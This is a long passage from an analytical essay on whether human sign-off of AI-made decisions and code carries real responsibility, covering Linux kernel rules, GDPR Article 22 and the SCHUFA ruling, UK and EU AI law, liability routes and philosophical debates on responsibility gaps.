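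Staged release reduces the harm from faulty code but doesn't help anyone understand the code better. A company first gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for errors. If errors appear, it restores the previous version. If damage depends only on the number of customers affected and the time, a fault that reaches 1 per cent of customers for ten minutes does one 3,600th of the damage of a fault that reaches all of them for six hours. Staged release would greatly reduce the harm from an outage like Amazon's in March. It would help less with a leak of customer records, which restoring an earlier version can't undo, or with a fault that appears only months later.

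Rollback does help engineers explain errors afterward. If the errors stop when they withdraw one change, they know which change caused the errors and who submitted it. But they may still be unable to say why the change was made as it was, if the only explanation is that the AI wrote it that way.

### Rules that hold the submitter responsible

The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that most of the internet's servers run on, put the duty mainly on the person who submits the code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the work under the project's licence. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally make that certification. Whoever signs must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Contributors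 should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model.

The arrangement resembles the signature rule for American lawyers, and it suits a submitter better than the rule reported at Amazon suits a senior engineer. The submitter decides whether to use AI, how much code to generate and when to send it, while the senior engineer has to answer for code that other people chose to produce. Submitters also sign at their own pace, unless an employer pays for the work and sets targets.

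"Full responsibility" has limits, though. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a company whose servers crash will generally have no claim against the volunteer who signed. In practice, responsibility is closer to owing an explanation than to liability, and it means answering questions, fixing the fault and possibly losing the trust of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel.

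Some projects also require someone other than the submitter to check the work. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, and the software-security group OWASP require human review of every change, according to Newman and colleagues. The Linux kernel's maintainers also review what they receive, and the kernel's documentation says they waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes. It therefore requires an AI assistant that finds a significant bug to try to reproduce it first, and to disclose if it could not. This moves the work of checking back to the submitters, who saved time by using AI.

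Maintainers can question a submitter about the code, since they cannot see whether the submitter has read it. A respondent quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) refuses to treat a mostly AI-generated change as ready for review if no human can explain or maintain it. This test is sensible and takes little effort, but a submitter can cheat by passing the reviewer's question to the AI and pasting back the reply. Some of the engineers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that this already happens, and that they end up coaching a colleague's agent through the colleague.

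## European law on decisions made solely by machines

If software refuses someone a loan or a job in the European Union, that person may have a right to an explanation and to a review by a human. This can depend on how much a human took part in the refusal, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has stricter rules for decisions that machines make alone. An organisation can avoid those rules by adding a person, so regulators and courts have had to decide when that person's involvement counts. The EU's newer AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of certain systems even if they only advise.

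### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

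An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

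Suppose an EU employer used the hiring system that ranked April last. If the system rejected her by itself, the employer would need one of those three justifications. If Herbert took a real part in the decision, Article 22 would not apply, although discrimination law and the rest of the GDPR still would. Involving Herbert would therefore relieve the employer of substantial duties, even though he cannot see the bias.

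In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The proposal keeps the word "solely".

### When a human's involvement counts

European data protection authorities have long held that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

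A clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a score lacks the required authority. Cigna's medical directors, by ProPublica's account, had the authority and the training but never opened the patient's file, so their batch signatures would fail the last requirement. Herbert's case is harder because a ranking without reasons is not enough, but his review might qualify if he read every application himself and used the ranking as one input.

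These requirements rule out nominal oversight but not automation bias. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the authority and competence to disagree, and they could see the mammogram themselves. A regulator would almost certainly say that the radiologists made the decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a stricter view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends presuming that a process is automated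 wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It presents this as advice on good design, not as an interpretation of the law.

The EDPS has since turned this advice into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Its questions cover whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during reviews, and whether operators can halt the whole system without reprisal. It also recommends measuring how many errors operators detect and regularly planting errors to test them, much as researchers did with doctors and Anthropic did with its testers. Failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", which directly addresses Elish's moral crumple zone. But ticking every box does not prove compliance with the law.

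According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human correction is not fit for use. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025), adopted by data protection authorities from around the world, likewise holds that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the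 actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to step in, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if it plays a decisive role in whether a bank grants a loan. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. They found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

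The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. April was in a similar position, since Herbert could tell her only that the system ranked her last.

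The ruling applies even when a bank employee nominally signs off, because the automated decision already exists by the time the employee opens the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise interprets the judgment as covering banks where humans took part but followed the score almost every time. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA needs a legal justification for calculating the score, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

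But the CJEU did not examine how anyone at the bank worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how closely lenders follow it. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders often overruled it, so a credit agency's legal duties may depend on how lenders use its scores.

A high rate of agreement with a score is also ambiguous, as it is for Claude Code's permission prompts. If the score is accurate, a diligent loan officer may reach the same answer in almost every case. The judgment gives no way to tell this officer from one who never reads the file.

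The reasoning also applies less clearly to an organisation that builds its own scoring system. Such an organisation can explain how the system works, so the loophole that worried the judges is smaller. The regulators' rule against fabricated involvement would still apply.

In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what explanation an applicant can expect. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data had affected the result and how, in terms they could understand, so a formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

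### An invented flat application

Suppose Lena applies to rent a flat. The letting company buys a risk score for each applicant from an outside agency, and an employee, Tomas, makes the final decision. Over a year, 300 applicants score below 40 out of 100. Tomas may accept any of them, but he spends about ten seconds on each and rejects 294, including Lena, who scored 35.

A 98 per cent rejection rate seems to count as "almost all cases", and being refused a home is plausibly as significant as being refused a loan. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the agency made an automated decision when it gave Lena her score. It must be able to justify that decision under one of the three exceptions and explain it to her. Consent would be a weak justification if every landlord in town demanded the score, because she would have had no real choice.

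If Tomas instead read each file, called former landlords and accepted 100 of the 300, the score would no longer play a determining role. Lena's rejection would be a human decision, so Article 22 would not apply.

The case is harder if Tomas makes all those calls and still rejects 294 because the score is nearly always right. He would meet every condition regulators set for meaningful involvement, but a court that looked only at how often he followed the score could still treat the score as the decision. He could help settle the matter by keeping notes of what he checked and why he agreed.

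In each version, the GDPR's duties fall on the agency and the letting company, because they decide why and how to use Lena's data. Tomas does not owe her an explanation under the GDPR, and she would normally bring any claim under it against the companies. If a signature fails the test, the employer therefore faces more legal risk than the person who signed.

### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

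The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. British courts do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, but a score that largely determines the outcome should still count as evidence against meaningful human involvement.

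The larger change is from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

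A British employer therefore has less to gain than an EU employer does from having someone sign off in name only, because in Britain admitting that a process is automated brings a list of duties rather than a ban. But people in Britain also lose some protection against being judged by a machine at all.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has looked at how employers use recruitment software. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported human decisions, but its *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence indicating that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

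In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and rejects the reds after a glance. The ICO considers those red rejections solely automated. The test applies to each candidate rather than to the process as a whole, so the successful candidates in the same competition may well have had a human decision. An employer therefore cannot use the time a manager spent on the shortlist as evidence that somebody considered the candidates who were left off it.

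The ICO also rejects the argument that people were involved because they designed the tool and set its weights. They did so before any particular candidate applied, so they could not have considered that candidate. Likewise, the Cigna officials who wrote PxDx's list did not judge any individual claim.

Human involvement has to come before the decision takes effect. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes involvement from human intervention, a review that a person can request after an automated decision. Even a good appeals team therefore doesn't make the original decision a human one. Review on request also leaves most wrong decisions in place if few people appeal, and Cigna expected few of its patients to do so.

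The details could still change. The ICO's guidance was in draft in August 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a statutory code will follow, which courts must take into account. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring whether certain cases have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to protect people by declaring that batch signatures don't count as meaningful involvement, or it could declare that they do.

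The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had a working reject button, even if the officer never used it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as many AI medical devices. Tools that help lawyers write briefs or programmers write code generally fall outside this category. Having a human sign off does not take a hiring or credit-scoring system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

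Article 14 mostly applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

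Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". DLA Piper notes that Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight.

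That list of requirements doesn't mention time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include a manageable caseload, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An employer could give Herbert a training course and a reject button, then send him 500 applications to review in one morning. Whether that breaks the law would depend on how a regulator or court interpreted "support".

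The Act would still help April. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems, including the AI's role in those decisions. The right applies even if Herbert made the final decision, so April's prospective employer could not refuse to explain on the grounds that he, not the AI, had made the final click.

The Act's oversight rules fit agents less well, because an agent may take hundreds of small actions with no obvious point to intervene. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages every hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of delegating them, while reviewing overall patterns would miss much of what matters to her. They propose that she set rules and conditions for escalation in advance, then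 inspect the results and revise the rules. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14, though such an agent would usually not be high-risk anyway.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, but the Act does not expressly require the provider or deployer to show that overseers resist that tendency.

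The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that automation bias comes partly from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that requiring providers to promote awareness does not adequately address either cause. A provider can write a warning, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the machine. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator cannot easily establish what a reviewer was thinking when they made a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

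The experiments support them. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled the doctors despite their training. A deployer could train every reviewer and keep the certificates, yet still have reviewers who catch very few errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) similarly concludes that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

One defence of the Act is that no single catch rate would suit both a hospital and a bank, and that standards can be updated faster than legislation. That defence depends on the standards containing something measurable, and the EDPS's planted errors and caseload limits would be a good start.

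### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. For now, an EU radiologist or recruiter cannot rely on Articles 14 and 26 of the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

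McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or who the human in the loop should be. This criticism is fairer of Article 26, which leaves the choice of person and the working conditions largely to the deployer, than of Article 14, which describes in some detail what the human must be able to do.

### Who would compensate a victim

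The AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no right to damages. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

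The directive would have done little for most people harmed by an error that a human had signed off on. Its preamble excluded harm that followed from a human's own assessment when the AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act, as in any ordinary case. That reasoning is sensible for a doctor who could have judged the advice, but much less so for Herbert, because it is hard to find fault in his act even though the act itself is easy to identify.

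A victim must therefore rely on other laws:

| Route | Who pays | Harm covered | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | The organisation that misused the data | Financial loss or distress | A breach of the GDPR that caused actual harm |
| Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Usually the maker of the product, including software | Injury, or damage to private property or data | A defect that caused the harm |
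| National fault-based law | Whoever was at fault, often through their employer | Varies by country | Usually fault, harm and a causal link |

Lena could claim under the GDPR if the agency or the letting company broke Article 22, but she would also have to prove distress or a financial loss. A company could reply that a careful human would have rejected her as well. The companies could not easily shift the blame to Tomas, because in April 2024 the CJEU held that an organisation does not escape liability just by showing that someone working under its authority ignored its instructions.

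The new product rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They impose strict liability, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured patient shows that it is likely to exist. But the rules do not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so they would not help Lena or April. April would have to sue the employer under discrimination law, and would first have to present facts suggesting that her race or gender had played a part.

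Suppose an AI reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, as its maker disclosed, and a careful radiologist accepts its reading of one of the other five. The maker can argue that an occasional error is not a defect, and the radiologist can argue that a competent colleague would have made the same mistake. If a court accepts both arguments, the patient bears the loss unless some other insurance or compensation scheme pays.

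## Who is to blame when the signer could not have checked

A legislature can decide who pays for an error that got past a human reviewer, but it can't make that reviewer deserve blame. Whether the reviewer does depends partly on working conditions, which differed a good deal between the cases:

| Who signed | Could they have checked? | Could they refuse? | Who set the volume? | Who gained? | Who has had to answer? |
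|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's medical directors | Any one claim, but not all of them | Unclear; Cigna scored them on speed | Cigna's managers | Cigna | Cigna, in a lawsuit still under way |
| Doctors advised by an AI | Usually | Yes, but wrongly overruling the AI could lead to a lawsuit | The hospital | Patients and the hospital, when the AI works | In mock trials, the radiologist |
| Doctors reviewing prescription renewals in Utah | Only in part, without full medical records | Yes | Doctronic | Doctronic, and patients who want quick renewals | Nobody so far |
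| Lawyers signing briefs | Citations, yes; omissions, often not | Yes, at some cost | The lawyer, the firm or co-counsel | The lawyers, who saved time | Mostly the lawyers who signed |
| Users of Claude Code | Some commands | Yes | The user and Anthropic | The user and Anthropic | The user, under Anthropic's terms |
| Engineers reviewing code | Most single changes, but not a long queue | Yes, at the price of delay | Colleagues using agents, and managers who promoted them | The company | Amazon blamed "user error" |
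| Bank staff applying a credit score | The applicant's file, but not the score | Unclear | The lender | The lender and the credit agency | The credit agency and the lender |

In most of these cases, the signer could have checked any single item, but someone else had a lot of influence over the number of items and benefited from the speed. Lawyers are the main exception, since many of them set their own pace and kept the time they saved. Bank staff are a different kind of exception, because more time would not have shown them how the agency calculated the score.

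Who was held responsible depended more on which rule applied than on who had control. Rule 11 is aimed at the lawyer who signs, American benefits law and the GDPR at the organisation, and Anthropic's terms at the customer. The philosophical question is whether any of them deserved the blame.

### Matthias and Sparrow: nobody had enough control

Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. He then gives the rover software that learns which ground is safe to cross. If this rover drives into a hole, the operator can say that the software made the decision, and the programmer can say that the rover learned from terrain it met only after landing. Better engineering can't remove all such errors, because a system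 that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics cannot settle who is responsible for errors, because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best doesn't rule errors out. This is the weakest step in his argument, at least for work that people sign off in bulk. A company that knows its system gets three cases in a hundred wrong may not know which three, but it can decide whether to accept that rate, warn people or pay for a careful review. Cigna's officials had estimated how many nerve tests their list would reject, so they could answer for the decision to use it without knowing which patients it would affect.

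Matthias's argument better fits the case of Herbert, the recruiter whose software ranked April last and had a bias he could not see. But his employer might still have found the bias by comparing how the system ranked different groups. There is a responsibility gap only if sensible tests would have missed the bias.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, quotes his main claim, that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemies. Without such a person, Sparrow wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". His concern is respect, so it would remain even if the weapons made few mistakes. April could make a milder version of this complaint, that nobody thought her application important enough to take responsibility for the decision on it.

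Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, such as a monument to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than the message of respect. This reply is strong in medicine. A woman whose cancer the Swedish screening programme found with AI would hardly have preferred two fully responsible radiologists who missed it. The reply is weaker for Cigna's patients. If ProPublica's account is right, nobody gave the wrongly denied patients' cases any attention, and they didn't get better decisions either.

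### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example from sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A careful radiologist accepts a rare wrong reading from a well-tested AI |
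| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their decision to other people | Herbert cannot tell April why she came last |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A suspect asks why the police kept him in custody, and the officer can cite only a risk score |
| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | An engineer leaves code as the AI wrote it and sends it for review |

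Gaps in responsibility and gaps in explanation can occur separately. Andrew Dietderich of Sullivan & Cromwell took responsibility for the firm's false citations but only partly explained them. At Cigna, the people who wrote the list could explain why it rejected a claim, while the doctor whose name was on the letter might know nothing about the patient. A legal right to an explanation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, helps with gaps in explanation but does little about gaps in responsibility.

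Officials who met citizens used to have much of the discretion in public agencies. The gap in public accountability arises because software moves some of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whom citizens cannot easily question. Utah has narrowed this gap by publishing its memorandum and figures on Doctronic.

Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Some people fall short because they don't realise they have a duty. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure, like soldiers whose superiors push them to use a new weapon unlawfully. The Delaware lawyer who signed a brief that reached him at the last minute belongs in the second group.

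Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a bureaucracy can produce gaps without any learning machine, and PxDx, which is only a list, supports this point. Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires, in part, that a system respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. PxDx does not meet this requirement. It would have rejected Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test whatever his file contained about his bone pain, as long as the codes on the bill stayed the same, and signing the denial in a batch did not correct this.

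### When nobody was careless

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that technology has created a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If some human is responsible for what the machine did, there is no gap. If no human is, nobody is a suitable target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one and there is still no gap.

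The second half is too quick. April's demand makes sense before she knows whether anyone was at fault, and asking is how she would find out. Tigard seems to accept something like this in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, which treats the demand for answers as a way of locating responsibility. If a full answer showed that everyone had taken proper care, April might have to give up on blame, but her demand would not have been a mistake.

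Königs limits where gaps can arise, though he does not deny that they exist. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but this does not excuse her, because she should have tried to reduce the risk. A gap is therefore possible only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs also requires that the machine's autonomy be the reason nobody is responsible.

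On this definition, PxDx did not create a responsibility gap. It has almost no autonomy, and if the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, both the doctors and their managers knew that nobody was reading the files. There is also no gap when a lawyer signs a brief without reading it.

It is difficult to assign blame when a good system misreads a patient's scan, because the maker, the hospital and the radiologist may all have been careful. Königs thinks such a responsibility gap is fairly harmless, because it gives nobody permission to be careless and it may still be fair to make someone pay compensation without blaming them.

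The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI to a bridge that collapses although everybody took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comparison is convincing only if people agree on what care requires. Engineers have standards for bridges, but whether AI can have similar ones is still in dispute. For sign-off, a court or profession would have to decide how long a doctor should spend on an AI's recommendation before accepting it. Until one does, an employer who allows thirty seconds can call that reasonable.

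Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Königs anticipated this objection, writing that if a gap is troubling by definition, his claim would be that there are none. They disagree mostly about what “responsibility gap” means, and settling that would not help the patient whose scan was misread.

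### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having because they can help with tragic choices. In a tragic choice, two obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person only moves the guilt, but a machine feels none. We get this relief from guilt only if we stop looking for a human to blame for the machine's choice.

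Few of the signers faced a choice like this. Whether van Terheyden needed his blood test was a medical question with an answer, and anyone can look up whether a court case exists. The Swedish triage rule comes closest, because radiologists' time is scarce and a second reading for one woman leaves less time for others. It would be unfair to hold the people who adopted the rule guilty of each tumour it missed. But they are still the right people to ask why the threshold was chosen, so even here only part of their responsibility should disappear.

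Danaher also considers the worry that companies will use complicated software to avoid responsibility, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertisements that its automated system had helped to place. Danaher answers that an organisation should have to show openly that a choice really is tragic before delegating it.

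Sign-off lets a company hide the software's part in a decision behind a person. According to ProPublica, Cigna did this in letters that put a doctor's name on decisions software had made.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time, but we still blame them for the crash because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. It requires that the person had a real choice at the earlier time, had some ability to foresee what might follow, and chose wrongly. A signer who cannot check the work may likewise be to blame for having agreed to sign such work.

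Often, blame doesn't need to be traced to an earlier choice. A doctor who signs 50 unopened claims knows while signing that nobody has read them. Tracing matters when people are trying to do the job and can't. A programmer facing the sixtieth permission prompt of the day may no longer take in what it says, and deciding to concentrate may not help for long. If the programmer is to blame for approving a dangerous command, it is for choosing to work through prompts for hours when there were alternatives. That choice is harder to excuse now that Anthropic has published how sharply people's performance fell after 50 prompts.

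Suppose Herbert runs the personnel department and bought the hiring software himself, turning down a version that gave reasons because it cost more. We can easily trace his responsibility back to that choice. Now suppose he joined last month, on probation, and his manager told him to use the software. He could still have refused or resigned, but how much blame he deserves for not doing so also depends on what he stood to lose. A new recruit who might lose his job and then his flat has a much better excuse than a law partner who only had to make an awkward phone call.

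The recruit, Herbert, can still do things that take little effort, such as telling the manager in writing that the ranking is impossible to check. This may not change the ranking, but the manager could then hardly claim to have believed that Herbert was catching errors. Herbert should also avoid signing anything that says he has verified the result. It is hard to see what more we could fairly ask of him.

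Tracing can also fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm. It is difficult to say how much foresight is enough, but a sensible requirement is roughly that the signer could have expected an error of that kind. Everyone knows that software makes mistakes, so if that were enough, anybody who used a computer at work would be to blame for whatever it got wrong. Tracing would almost never succeed if the signer had to foresee the exact error. A recruiter can expect that hiring software might be biased. The participants in the heart-sound experiment could expect an occasional mistake from their AI, but hardly that it would start getting everything wrong. In a real hospital, that failure would trace more naturally to whoever should have been monitoring the system.

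Sometimes the signer made no earlier choice they can be blamed for. An engineer may have agreed to review a few changes a day before colleagues began using coding agents. At Meta, the amount of code per developer roughly tripled in a year. A reviewer there never agreed to the longer queue, which grew gradually. They can be blamed only for deciding each day to carry on, and by then refusing would hold up the whole team.

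Responsibility can be traced past the signer to whoever delegated the work to a machine. Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's argument that delegating a decision does not reduce one's responsibility for it. On this view, hospital managers who let software divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is bad, as when two parties sensibly take their dispute to an arbitrator. But an arbitrator listens to both sides, so managers can use this defence only if they had good reason to think that the software, or the person checking it, would consider what mattered.

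### Managers who set quotas

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, sometimes none of them did enough, or knew enough, to deserve blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this problem worse by adding more people to the chain, such as those who supply the data and those who train the system.

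PxDx involved many people, and each could say that others were responsible. The people who wrote the list could say that a doctor would look at every case, and the doctors could say that specialists had written the list.

These excuses apply to individual denials but are much weaker for the number of denials, which fewer people controlled. A manager who sets a quota can work out whether reviewers have time to check properly without knowing which items are wrong. The calculation requires only the number of items, the number of reviewers and the time a proper check takes. A manager who never did it was careless, and on Königs's view no responsibility gap excuses carelessness. The person who set the quota may therefore meet the conditions for blame more fully than the person who signed.

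The manager could reply that the machine is so accurate that full checks are unnecessary. This is a good reply only if somebody has measured the errors, as Meta did when it let more code through without human review. The manager could also reply that the quota came from higher up. This shifts some of the blame to whoever set it, but a middle manager who could see that the target was impossible should at least have reported it, just as Herbert should have.

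Blaming the manager does not have to mean blaming the signer less. Baum and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on overseeing agents, reject the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. Two people can both be fully answerable for the same harm. Compensation, however, has to be divided, because the patient's loss has a fixed size.

The problem is hardest when there is no quota. If every engineer uses an agent to write somewhat more code, the review queue may become unmanageable even though nobody decided that it should. There may be nobody to blame until somebody measures the queue and the people who could shorten it learn that reviews are falling behind.

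### What a signature can take on

A signer can't close the gap by agreeing to take the blame. Agreement can transfer liability. For example, a person who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, without having done anything wrong. But if Herbert signed a form accepting all blame for the software's decisions, he would not become guilty of discrimination that he could not detect. He might have been foolish to sign, and the employer who wrote the form would look worse.

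A person who is not to blame for a mistake may still have a duty to answer for it. Baum and colleagues describe a research leader whose AI agent handles her messages and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They argue that even if she had given the agent sensible rules and checked its work regularly, she would still owe the people affected an answer, such as a justification, an excuse or an apology. They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with strict liability, because it does not depend on fault.

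The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that the signer had no chance to respond to a danger she could not see. Baum and colleagues borrow a reply from Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, that she could have taken precautions against that type of harm earlier, even though she had no opportunity at the moment of the error. This argument resembles tracing but doesn't require the earlier choice to have been wrong. She also owes her victim less than she would under tracing, only an answer unless it turns out that she was at fault.

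This account fits people who choose a system and decide what it may do, such as Eric Brandwine with his agents at Amazon, or a Linux contributor who submits AI-written code. It doesn't fit the newly hired Herbert well, because he chose neither the software nor its settings. Baum and colleagues also say that token oversight does not count as oversight, and that people should delay using a system if they cannot oversee it properly. Herbert's employer would have to make that decision.

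A duty to answer for a decision is of little use if the person who has it can't find the answer. Dietderich could at least question his colleagues and correct the motion. A doctor who signed thousands of denials may be unable, two months later, to say anything about one of them beyond what is in the letter. If an employer wants a signature to carry this duty, the signer needs access to the system's records and the authority to reopen a decision. *Find the Gap* quotes Tigard's point that holding people to account is often a way "to help others learn from their mistakes", but a signer who can't explain an error or change the process will not learn much from it.

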